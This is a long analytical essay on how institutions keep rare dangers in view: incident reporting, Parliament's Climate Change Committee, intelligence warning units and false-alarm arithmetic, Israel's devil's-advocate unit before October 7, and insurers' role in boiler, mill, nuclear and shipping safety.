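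NASA's aviation reporting figures are also hard to interpret. Reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when airlines cut their schedules during the pandemic. NASA called the rise in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But the 2023 total was slightly below the 2019 total, so the recovery in air traffic could account for most of the rise. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against treating the number of these voluntary reports as valid statistics.

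Nuclear reports are harder to withhold, because inspectors and plant records provide a partial check. Operators filed more than 2,000 full reports a year in the late 1980s. The number has fallen since then, and most of the fall probably reflects fewer faults, because sudden shutdowns have become much rarer too. With fewer inspectors checking for unreported faults, the NRC will find it harder to tell whether any further fall reflects fewer faults or less reporting.

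A regulator can also reduce the number of reports by changing the rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed ending the annual reports in which plants describe how they manage worker fatigue, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). If the NRC ends them, the absence of fatigue reports will not indicate how tired the workers are.

There is still a good argument for asking for fewer reports. Linda Connell, then director of NASA's aviation reporting system, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 while reports reached record numbers. About ten part-time experts reviewed every report, but they could fully process only 20 per cent. The NRC similarly argued for dropping some immediate notices of non-emergency events so that its staff could concentrate on events needing prompt action. Industry groups quoted in the NRC's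 *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021) said they would lose little, since they learned mainly from full event reports, inspection reports and the industry's own database. Cutting duplicate notices does little harm if the fuller reports are still written and read.

### Who has to answer?

An agency can collect useful warnings and still not act on them. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found in existing FAA data 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had come close to each other there. In 85 of them the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had enough data to identify the danger, but had not moved the helicopter route.

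The British Parliament tried to prevent this kind of silence in climate policy. Climate change is gradual, unlike a rare disaster, but ministers are similarly tempted to postpone action. The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the independent Climate Change Committee to report to Parliament each year, normally by 30 June, on whether the country is meeting its emissions targets. Ministers cannot dictate the report's contents. The government must respond to its points by 15 October, although ministers can extend this deadline by an order that Parliament may reject.

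In practice the government's answer often comes later. The energy secretary laid the 2024 reply before Parliament on 17 December (Miliband, 2024, *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 progress report to Parliament*). The House of Commons ordered the next one, *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (UK Government, 2025), to be printed on 29 October 2025. It goes through the recommendations one by one. On the committee's first priority, cheaper electricity, ministers promised to set out plans "in due course".

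A vague answer at least gives the Climate Change Committee something to return to. Its *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026), published the following June, again put cheaper electricity first. The committee acknowledged that the government had removed some policy costs from bills, but judged this insufficient. In September, MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee questioned the Climate Change Committee's chief executive about the report in their session *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026).

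The duty to answer recommendations has not led ministers to accept most of them. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, analysed replies to 592 recommendations made between 2009 and 2020. The government accepted 23 per cent, and only 2 per cent in full. According to CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations* (2025), the government rejected 47 per cent of the advice on cutting emissions and gave a non-committal answer to another 31 per cent.

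Repeating advice seems to help, at least when the advice is about adapting to climate change. Ministers were nearly five times more likely to accept adaptation recommendations that the committee had made before. This is a correlation, and the committee may repeat advice when it senses that ministers are becoming more willing to accept it. Dudley and colleagues also measured written acceptance, which is easier than action. Ministers were less likely to accept advice on emissions from buildings if it included targets, so a committee could raise its acceptance rate by asking for less.

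The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board had no such right to an answer. The World Health Organization and the World Bank set it up in 2018, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to assess the world's readiness for health emergencies. In its first report, in September 2019, the board said the world was not prepared, according to CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics*. COVID-19 appeared about three months later, too soon for even a prompt reply to have changed much. But the board kept reporting for years afterwards, and governments could ignore those reports without explaining why.

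In its last assessment, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, the GPMB warns that a decade of investment has not kept pace with the risk. Health Policy Watch reported that the board would close later in 2026.

The Climate Change Committee is harder to close because its duties are set out in an Act of Parliament, but a majority in Parliament could repeal the Act. In October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal it if it won the next election, according to Ward's *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (2025). The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie put repeal on the Commons agenda on 2 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). Such motions rarely become law, and supporters of repeal have to argue for it in public and win a vote.

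## Can a permanent warning unit stay credible when most of its warnings prove false?

Some governments employ people full-time to produce strategic warning, which is intelligence that a major threat is developing, given early enough for leaders to act. Major attacks are rare, so most of their warnings will turn out to be wrong.

### What a warning analyst does

Much of the method comes from Cynthia Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Defense Department, according to her monograph *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Her *Anticipating Surprise* explains how analysts list indicators, the things an enemy would probably have to do before attacking. An army might cancel leave, move fuel and field hospitals forward, or change its radio codes. Analysts draw up the list from the enemy's military doctrine, its behaviour in earlier crises and logic.

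Each indicator needs a baseline, a record of what is normal. Armies move fuel and cancel leave for exercises as well as for attacks, so analysts have to know how many units usually train near the border in autumn before they can tell whether this autumn is different. They also have to combine reports that point in different directions. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) gives the example of fighters who are drilling at a border fence but are short of ammunition. Both reports may be true, but analysts can't conclude much from either one alone.

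The analyst then has to warn leaders who did not ask for a warning. Grabo insisted that "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. Proctor (2024) likewise defines warning as an explicit communication meant to prompt a decision. But unlike Britain's Climate Change Committee, a warning analyst usually has no right to an answer. An analyst who waits for hard evidence may also warn too late, but may not convince anyone without it.

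### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a unit watches for one kind of attack, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. In a year when the attack is coming, the unit raises an alarm 90 per cent of the time. In a year when it isn't, the unit raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 such years there would be 10 attacks, and the unit would warn of 9. It would also raise 99 false alarms in the 990 years without an attack. Only 9 of its 108 alarms would be true, or about 8 per cent:

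P(attack | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083.

A warning unit can be useful even if eleven in twelve of its alarms are false, though a minister who noticed that rate might conclude otherwise. An alarm raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 12, while a year without an alarm lowers it to about 1 in 900.

To make half its alarms true while still catching 90 per cent of attacks, the unit would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. It could more easily reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence before issuing a warning, as a watchkeeper does after learning that signals are rare, but it would then miss more attacks.

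The unit would raise an alarm about once every nine years and a true one about once every 111 years, so most ministers would leave office without seeing it proved right. If it watched fifty unrelated threats of this kind, it would raise five or six alarms a year, and one would be true about every two years. Leaders could then judge the unit by its record, but they would also have to deal with many more false alarms.

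Researchers disagree about how much false alarms damage credibility. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. But in 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found that, among more than 4,000 people surveyed in the south-eastern states, the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Casualties are better evidence than survey answers, although places with many false alarms may differ in other ways. A government that mobilises an army for nothing loses far more than a household that shelters for a few minutes, and its officials will remember who recommended the mobilisation.

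### From the Watch Committee to Kuwait

North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950 surprised the American government. By the end of the year the American intelligence agencies had a joint Watch Committee to look for signs of further attacks, and in the mid-1950s they gave it a permanent staff, the National Indications Center. Grabo worked for the committee throughout its existence. In its regular reports, the committee usually concluded that no attack on the United States was imminent. The agencies closed both bodies in 1975.

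In 1979 the director of central intelligence assigned the work to one senior official, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, who was to advise the director and coordinate warning across the agencies. Charles Allen held the post in July 1990, when Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait of stealing Iraq's oil revenue and sent his best troops to the border. Iraq had mobilised more than 100,000 troops by 25 July, according to Al-Monitor (2015). That day Allen issued a "warning of war", in which he put the chance of an Iraqi military operation at better than 60 per cent.

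According to a declassified chronology on GulfLINK (1996), a Defense Department website, US intelligence warned the Bush administration on 27 or 28 July 1990 that Iraq might invade Kuwait. Iraq switched on its air defence radars on 29 July. On 1 August Allen warned that an attack was close, and Iraqi troops crossed the border within a day.

The administration had reasons for doubt. Arab leaders told President Bush that Saddam was bluffing to get money, and many analysts expected him to seize a border oilfield at most. The United States had held a small military exercise with the United Arab Emirates that month, but it sent no force to protect Kuwait.

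Allen's warnings are a good argument for having a specialist, but they are one case, and judging the post would also require a count of its false alarms. Two years later the director of central intelligence, Robert Gates, set up a task force in response to what Hanauer and Connell call the failure to warn of the invasion. That description is fair by Grabo's standard, because Allen had warned twice but had not convinced the people who could act. The task force found the government's warning work "under-funded" and "unprofessionalized", and concluded that no major warning failure in fifty years had come from a simple lack of information. It wanted the warning officer to be clearly accountable for warning, which did not fully happen until 2006.

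### A specialist's job or everyone's?

About five years after that reform, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, abolished the post, saying that "every officer is a warning officer". The CIA already held that "every analyst is a warning analyst" and that sound analysis in general is the best assurance of good warning, according to an editor's note to a paper by Davis (2003).

There is a reasonable case for this. The analyst who has followed a country for years knows best what is normal there, and a separate unit may lack that knowledge. Its existence may also give other analysts an excuse to stop looking, and it may raise too many alarms because alarms are all it produces. Clapper also did not leave warning entirely without an owner. *Change and Continuity*, an article published by the CIA, describes how he appointed a manager for each region and topic who was accountable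 for the agencies' combined work on it. In 2013 these managers became responsible for warning, alongside collection, counterintelligence and budgets.

Grabo thought warning needed people with time to piece together months of small signs, and that analysts busy with daily reports lacked that time. She also distrusted consensus, because most analysts may be wrong about an unusual event. Robert Hutchings and Gregory Treverton both chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments. They added that few ordinary analysts are trained in warning, and argued that nobody is accountable for a task that belongs to everyone.

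Naval Reactors makes nearly everyone responsible for safety and has a good record, but its engineers sign particular decisions and answer for them throughout their careers. An analyst who says nothing about an unlikely war leaves no such record. Still, American intelligence warned for months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, even though Clapper had abolished the warning post more than a decade earlier. But the troops were visible by satellite, and the agencies had unusually good information about Russian plans. A specialist is probably more useful when the evidence is thin and the threat falls outside everyone's daily work.

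### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

By 2024 the Director of National Intelligence had a senior adviser for warning, who had few staff, and the Pentagon ran a separate network for threats to military interests. A small Strategic Futures Group looked twenty years ahead and published a *Global Trends* report every four years. The 2017 edition described a hypothetical pandemic in 2023 that sharply reduced travel.

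In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group. The *Fact Sheet* from her office, ODNI, accuses it of neglecting its purpose and pushing "a partisan political agenda", and alleges that a draft of its next report broke professional standards. Outsiders cannot judge the charge about the draft without seeing it. Under the same reorganisation, the agencies' research arm was told to work on near-term problems rather than long-term concepts.

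Long-range work matters most for threats that have no indicator list. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) note that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had expected. They add that a technology can cause a strategic surprise without anyone intending it, which leaves analysts with no enemy preparations to watch. Langan Riekhof used to direct the Strategic Futures Group, so she has reason to value long-range work, but she and Lin also acknowledge that leaders may ignore a warning that comes too early or seems improbable.

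The next cuts were to the National Intelligence Council. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, a critical commentary by Curlee and Feinberg (2026), reports that Gabbard had removed the council's acting chair in May 2025 after he refused to "rethink" an assessment that undercut the administration's position in court. Analysts who saw that had reason to keep unwelcome warnings to themselves. The commentary also reports that Bill Pulte, who became acting director in June 2026, dismissed at least 21 of the council's career staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says about 20 people left, some by choice, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe. On 28 July Pulte announced a 30 per cent staff reduction across the office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

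Jay Clayton took office as director on 3 August, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Palmer writes in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (2026) that Clayton wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies. By November he was asking some of the dismissed staff to come back, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). If they refuse, the office will lose much of their knowledge of what is normal in the countries they watched.

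### Israel's devil's advocate

In spring 1973 the Israeli army partly mobilised in response to signs of an Egyptian attack, at a cost of millions of dollars. No attack came, and the head of military intelligence, who had called war unlikely, gained authority from being right. In early October he again called war unlikely, but Egypt and Syria attacked on the 6th.

Afterwards military intelligence set up a small devil's-advocate unit called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers argue against the accepted assessment and can send their papers directly to senior decision-makers. Few governments have done more to give dissent a permanent place, so the unit's failure to change anything in 2023 is especially discouraging.

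On 7 October 2023 Hamas fighters from Gaza killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head had written papers on 21 and 26 September disputing the belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving closer to Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. He made the same case at an annual intelligence meeting on 26 September and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day.

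This account comes from a letter, reported by Channel 12 television, that he wrote two months after the attack. He said the papers went to all decision-makers in the army and the political leadership, but that does not show who read them. Even a minister who accepted his argument might not have expected an invasion. His prediction, based on regional politics, was of a confrontation, which could have meant another round of rocket fire.

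Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for an invasion, and a sergeant in its signals unit, known only as V, warned senior officers that Hamas had practised it. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." No formal process combined V's evidence of Hamas's capabilities with the devil's advocate's argument about its intentions. In The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, a former head of the devil's-advocate unit holds that strategic warning has to combine all sources instead of relying on selected raw reports.

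The inquiries published since have mostly blamed a shared assumption. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, found it had known of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018 but had considered it unrealistic. Military intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that officials had dismissed contrary evidence or reinterpreted it to fit the belief that Hamas was deterred. In November 2025, a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the army's own investigations, found that intelligence had failed to warn despite having exceptionally good information.

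Agencies that investigate themselves may prefer to blame an assumption that everyone shared. Hanauer and Connell, writing from outside, put more of the blame on political and military leaders, who had moved intelligence resources away from Gaza and rejected their analysts' warnings. Leaders reply that nobody warned them of an "imminent planned invasion", a standard that Lawfare calls impossibly high for any intelligence service. The devil's-advocate unit also belongs to the organisation it criticises. Roll (*Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel*, 2025) notes that military officers, not civilian analysts, in effect lead Israel's analysis of impending war.

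Leaders can also reasonably discount dissent from an officer appointed to disagree, unless it comes with new facts. The alarm in the worked example is informative because it is nine times as likely in a year with an attack as in a year without one, but an officer who must dispute the accepted view regardless of the evidence is equally likely to do so in either kind of year. The unit's dissents would carry more weight if it sometimes reported that it had looked for a mistake and found none, and if it attached a probability to each warning, as Allen did.

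### Acting on an alarm that is probably false

A precaution is worth taking if its cost C is less than the probability of the attack p multiplied by the loss it would prevent, L:

C < p × L.

If a precaution would prevent $1.2 billion of damage, it is worth up to $100 million after an alarm that has a 1 in 12 chance of being true. Without the alarm, when the threat has a 1 in 100 chance of being real, it is worth only up to $12 million. Governments should therefore prepare measures that cost between these two amounts and use them when an alarm comes. Mobilising an army will often cost too much on a first alarm, but cancelling leave or moving a few aircraft may not.

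The early steps should also include looking for more evidence. In the worked example, a second alarm from an independent source of equal quality would raise the chance of an attack from 8 to 45 per cent, and a third would raise it to 88 per cent. But real sources are seldom independent. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that Israeli officials explained away all five. If they interpreted every sign using the same belief, the five together were little more informative than one.

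That night also shows how a graded response can fail. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that when an intelligence officer for the Gaza area heard that SIM cards there had been activated, he consulted a list of anomalies that together suggest an attack. But the army and Shin Bet later said that such cards had been activated before. Israel National News' *Calls, warnings, and failure* reports that senior officers held three late-night discussions, which led to no meaningful change in readiness. Nobody told the air force commander. Shin Bet did send a small team south, but it was suited to stopping a raid by a few gunmen. A small first step helps only if somebody has planned it for the worst plausible attack.

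An enemy can also make false alarms more common. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before the 1973 war, so its real preparations looked routine. Engineers who watch a reactor do not face this kind of deliberate deception.

Alerts also need an end date. The United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in 2002 and never lowered it below yellow, the middle of its five levels. In 2011 the government replaced it with alerts that expire unless officials extend them.

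The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* recommends naming an official who must turn each warning into action, and rehearsing that step before a crisis. It also asks leaders to defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning when the threat did not materialize, and calls this the hardest change to make. Some of those warnings may still have been correct, since an enemy that sees its target preparing may call off the attack. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) argues against sorting warnings only into successes and failures. A warning unit could instead record the probability it gave each threat and what leaders did in response. If about one in twelve of the threats it rated at 1 in 12 materialized, leaders would have good reason to keep listening even though most of those warnings proved false.

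## Can insurers be given a reason to stay worried?

An insurer with many customers regularly sees disasters that any one customer may never experience, much like a warning unit that watches many threats at once. If each of 500 mills has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in any year, most owners will never lose a mill, but a company insuring all of them will pay for about one fire a year. The insurer must also pay for the next fire whenever it comes, so it has money at stake even in quiet years. It may therefore want to inspect a mill long after the owner has stopped worrying.

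Insurance can also make owners careless, because the insurer will pay for the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. To limit it, insurers can inspect before offering cover, require precautions such as sprinklers, charge careful customers less, make customers pay the first part of any loss (the deductible), or refuse cover. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, also count safety advice, research and claims handling among the tools that can work like regulation.

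### Boilers and cotton mills

Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that recorded boiler explosions killed 710 people in Britain in the 1860s. In 1855 a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association that employed engineers to inspect its members' boilers. It refused to insure the boilers because it thought insurance would encourage carelessness. But owners wanted insurance, and from 1859 rival companies sold it together with inspection. They took so much business that in 1864 the association began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

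Many owners bought policies for as little as £100, mainly to get a cheap inspection, but the insurers sometimes didn't inspect. They had little financial reason to. Britain had at least 100,000 boilers and recorded about 48 explosions a year in the 1860s, so a boiler's annual chance of exploding was at most about 1 in 2,000. The expected payout on a £100 policy was therefore about a shilling a year, while the Manchester association charged 30 shillings a year per boiler. At that price, inspection would have paid for itself only on policies above about £3,000, even if it prevented every explosion. An explosion at Batley around 1880 killed 16 people and did about £3,000 of damage.

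In 1880 the association's chief engineer argued that competent inspections cost insurers more than letting boilers burst and paying for the damage, according to the Inangahua Times' *Steam Boilers*. A boiler in Halifax, insured since 1871, had burst and killed six people, and nobody had examined the inside for more than four years. He was competing with those insurers, but the arithmetic supports his argument.

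The insurers left most of the deaths out of their calculation. Before the Employers' Liability Act of 1880, injured workers and bereaved families could seldom win damages from an employer, so a stoker's death usually cost the owner and the insurer nothing. An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to pay for, and those depend largely on the law.

Deaths from boiler explosions fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to about 39 a year between 1880 and 1885, although the number of boilers was growing. Bartrip lists private inspection as one possible cause, along with stronger steel, better construction, better medical care and the new liability law. Inspection probably didn't contribute much. In 1870 fewer than a fifth of boilers were under independent inspection, and these tended to belong to careful owners. If an owner ignored a warning, the insurer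 could only refuse to renew the policy, and some condemned boilers kept running until they exploded.

American insurers later spent far more on inspection, about half of all premium income by the 1910s, according to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, about 22,000 of them dangerous. Fitch warned that any large saving on inspection risked a much larger increase in losses. The Manchester engineer had said the opposite, but American policies now covered deaths and injuries as well as property, sometimes for several hundred thousand dollars, which made inspection worth its cost to the insurer.

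Fire insurers went through a similar change. *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* recounts that Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, had installed a fire pump, better hoses and a fire wall, but his insurer would not lower his premium. In 1835 he and other owners founded a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures, so that members bear each other's losses. The mutual accepted only well-protected mills and later began inspecting them regularly. It promised to return unspent premiums at the end of each year, according to Hagley, an American business history library. If premiums ran short, it could demand more from every member.

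Edward Atkinson, who ran a similar company in Boston, wrote in 1900 that neither it nor the other factory mutuals had made such a demand in fifty years. His chapter, reprinted in *Yale Readings in Insurance*, is an insider's account, and a mutual that turns away dangerous mills will have fewer fires. But he also writes that the mutuals at first considered picker rooms, where machines opened raw cotton and fires often started, too dangerous to insure. After owners protected these rooms more heavily than the rest of the mill, the rooms lost a smaller share of their value to fire than the main buildings did. Choosing careful owners cannot explain this result, because the same people owned both.

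The same book records how automatic sprinklers performed in 8,942 fires. They put out 5,791 unaided and were practically useless in 483. In nearly half of the failures, somebody had turned off the water or the equipment was defective or incomplete. An inspector can find these faults before a fire occurs.

### The nuclear industry's shared bill

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what American nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident, because private investors would not otherwise risk building reactors. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service (2025).

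| Loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the public, first layer | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Harm to the public, second layer | Operators of all 95 covered reactors | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Harm to the public, surcharge | The same operators | Up to 5 per cent more, or about $750 million in total |
| Harm to the public beyond that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |
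| Stabilising and cleaning up the plant | Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual | At least $1.06 billion of cover per site |

Operators pay nothing for the second layer until an accident somewhere causes more than $500 million of public damage. All of them then pay an equal "retrospective premium", however well they have run their own plants. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a severe accident in any year, and such an accident would use up the whole layer. The expected charge for each reactor is then

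95 × (1/20,000) × $158 million ≈ $750,000 a year.

An operator's own reactor accounts for only 1/95 of this, or about $8,000. The rule therefore gives an operator little extra reason to run its own plant safely, but a strong reason to worry about everybody else's. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*. The law sets the obligation, so years without incidents do not reduce it. No operator has ever had to pay the charge. Claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer.

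That accident did lead the companies to start inspecting one another. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011. About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends two weeks at each site. A third are permanent inspectors, and the rest are on loan from other companies in the industry.

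INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president reads out the grades to the companies' chief executives in a private room. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain why on the spot, and a plant that receives a 5 has to shut. At the time of the commission's report, about 40 per cent of plants had a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

NEIL charges plants less if they have top grades from INPO, which its staff may read at INPO but not copy. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but in practice it is almost compulsory, and no company has ever left. The NRC requires every operator to have on-site insurance and only NEIL sells it, so a company that lost its cover could be unable to keep its reactors running.

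### Did the grades change anything?

The best-documented case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO reported serious problems there, including employees asleep at work. It sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the plant kept running for more than two years, until the NRC ordered it to shut down in 1987. The owner then submitted a recovery plan, and a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

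Across the industry, sudden shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure fell sharply after the 1980s. The Deepwater Horizon commission gave INPO some of the credit. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there is no outside group for comparison. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, credits the companies, the NRC and INPO together. INPO keeps its grades secret, so outsiders cannot test whether they predict trouble. Its regular visits did not prevent the hole at Davis-Besse.

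The premium discount is probably the weakest of the incentives. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses almost $1 million each day it is shut, so its owner already has good reason to avoid breakdowns. The executives' embarrassment in front of their peers may also matter more than the discount.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Factories in Gujarat also paid their auditors, but unlike those factories, a nuclear plant cannot choose its INPO team. The companies that fund INPO would also share the cost if its leniency with a dangerous plant led to an accident.

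This shared interest may be harder to maintain as new companies enter the industry. INPO's Jeff Place warns in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that a significant event at any plant, including a newcomer's, would create problems for the whole industry. But the retrospective charge applies only to reactors of 100 megawatts or more, so owners of some small reactors now under development would not have to contribute after somebody else's accident.

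The commission wanted the offshore oil industry to set up a similar body after the 2010 spill, but saw obstacles. Oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear companies, guard it from competitors and worry about breaking antitrust law. They also don't share the cost of each other's accidents, so BP and its partners had to pay for the spill themselves.

### Ships and the people who certify them

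Shipowners have insured one another against claims for injury, pollution and damage since the nineteenth century, through mutuals called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Twelve clubs now cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. In recent years each club has paid the first $10 million of a claim, all twelve have shared the next $90 million, and outside reinsurers have covered most of the cost above that. A club can demand extra money from its members after a bad year. Clubs often survey older ships before accepting them, because one bad ship can cost every member money.

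Insurers rely heavily on classification societies to assess the condition of a ship's hull and machinery. These societies survey ships and certify that they meet technical standards. London underwriters started the first register of ships in 1760 to find out what they were insuring. Shipowners disliked its grades and started a rival register in 1799. Both registers nearly went bankrupt before they merged in 1834.

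Today the owner chooses and pays the classification society, so an owner facing expensive repairs can look for a more lenient one. The tanker *Erika* changed societies in 1998, then broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. French courts later held the new society, RINA, partly responsible. The leading societies now require a ship to complete overdue surveys and repairs before it can transfer. Port inspectors in Europe also publish how often they detain ships certified by each society, which gives insurers and governments a check that does not depend on the owner.

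### Can an insurer do a regulator's work?

In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, while an agency's officials do not. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution gains an advantage over its competitors, because it can require the precaution and still offer a lower price. Graded premiums also let each customer decide whether a precaution is worth its cost, whereas a regulation usually applies to everyone.

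Leaking petrol tanks provide some of the best evidence for this. Michigan closed its public insurance fund for underground tanks in the 1990s, so owners had to buy private policies priced by the age and design of their tanks. Neighbouring states kept public funds that charged everyone roughly the same. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the change reduced leaks in Michigan by about 20 per cent, preventing more than 3,000 over eight years.

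Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, replied in 2022 that most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance causes. Lawmakers and activists were then proposing compulsory insurance for problems as different as gun violence and artificial intelligence. The Michigan study does not refute their argument, because it compared two kinds of insurance and could not show how owners would have behaved without insurance.

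Insurers also have weak reasons to invest in prevention. An insurer that pays to discover a useful precaution cannot easily stop rivals from copying it, and a customer may leave the year after the insurer has made its plant safer. When Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who insure company directors against lawsuits, they found that these insurers hardly monitored the companies. *The Dark Side of Insurance* adds that each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer losses, but insurers as a group depend on risk to stay in business.

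Both sides have evidence, but it mostly concerns losses that happen often. Thousands of tanks leak, so an insurer can learn which designs are dangerous and charge more to insure them. An insurer of rare disasters has few claims to learn from. Fitch thought it impossible to estimate the timing or cost of boiler catastrophes, and compared the attempt to predicting earthquakes from past ones.

### Cheap cover and the extreme tail

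After several years without large losses, insurers have more capital and cut premiums to compete for customers, which the trade calls a soft market. They may also relax their conditions, because a customer who dislikes an expensive precaution can find an insurer that doesn't require it. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the price of catastrophe reinsurance in the United States roughly doubled. By the end of the decade it had lost most of that increase, though the hurricane hazard had not fallen in proportion. Insurance prices therefore tend to follow recent losses, much as flood insurance purchases do in Gallagher's study.

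Sudden price rises can also weaken inspection. American liability insurance became so expensive in the mid-1980s that many firms began insuring themselves, which left no outside insurer with a reason to inspect them. *Hard Market Carries Big Risks* (2002), a letter in PropertyCasualty360 from a reader in the trade, estimates that as much as a fifth of the commercial market moved to self-insurance.

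Some mutuals can resist this cycle. NEIL has almost no competition, since it covers essentially all nuclear utility property in the United States, according to Captive International. The P&I clubs have agreed limits on how far one club can undercut another to win a ship. European competition officials have examined those limits more than once, because such limits can also keep prices high for careful owners.

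An insurer has no financial reason to worry about the part of a loss it could not pay. If an accident would cost L and the insurer has a smaller amount of capital, K, a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of the accident by Δp is worth only Δp × K a year to the insurer. Japan puts compensation alone for the Fukushima accident at about ¥9 trillion, or around $60 billion, while American insurers and operators would together pay about $16 billion for an accident of that size. A measure that lowered the yearly chance of such an accident by 1 in 10,000 would save the public an average of $6 million a year, but would be worth only $1.6 million a year to those who fund the pool. NEIL's ability to pay for damage to the plants is also limited. It aims to be able to cover two full-limit losses, and AM Best, a credit rating agency, warns that two such losses would put NEIL under financial stress.

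Raising the retrospective charge would give operators a larger stake, but only up to the amount they could pay without going bankrupt. The NRC had to consider the burden on operators in its 2021 report to Congress. Governments usually pay for losses beyond what operators can cover. After the September 2001 attacks, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to pay a large share of any future losses.

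Congress charges nuclear operators nothing for its implicit promise to help with costs above the $16 billion. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office valued the limit on their liability at about $600,000 a year per reactor, though that figure depends on accident probabilities that nobody can check against experience. Congress could charge a fee for this protection and raise it for plants with poor inspection results, as an insurer would. Operators would then have a reason to lobby against the fee, and each year without an accident would strengthen their case.

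## How long do investigation boards and memorials keep a disaster in mind?

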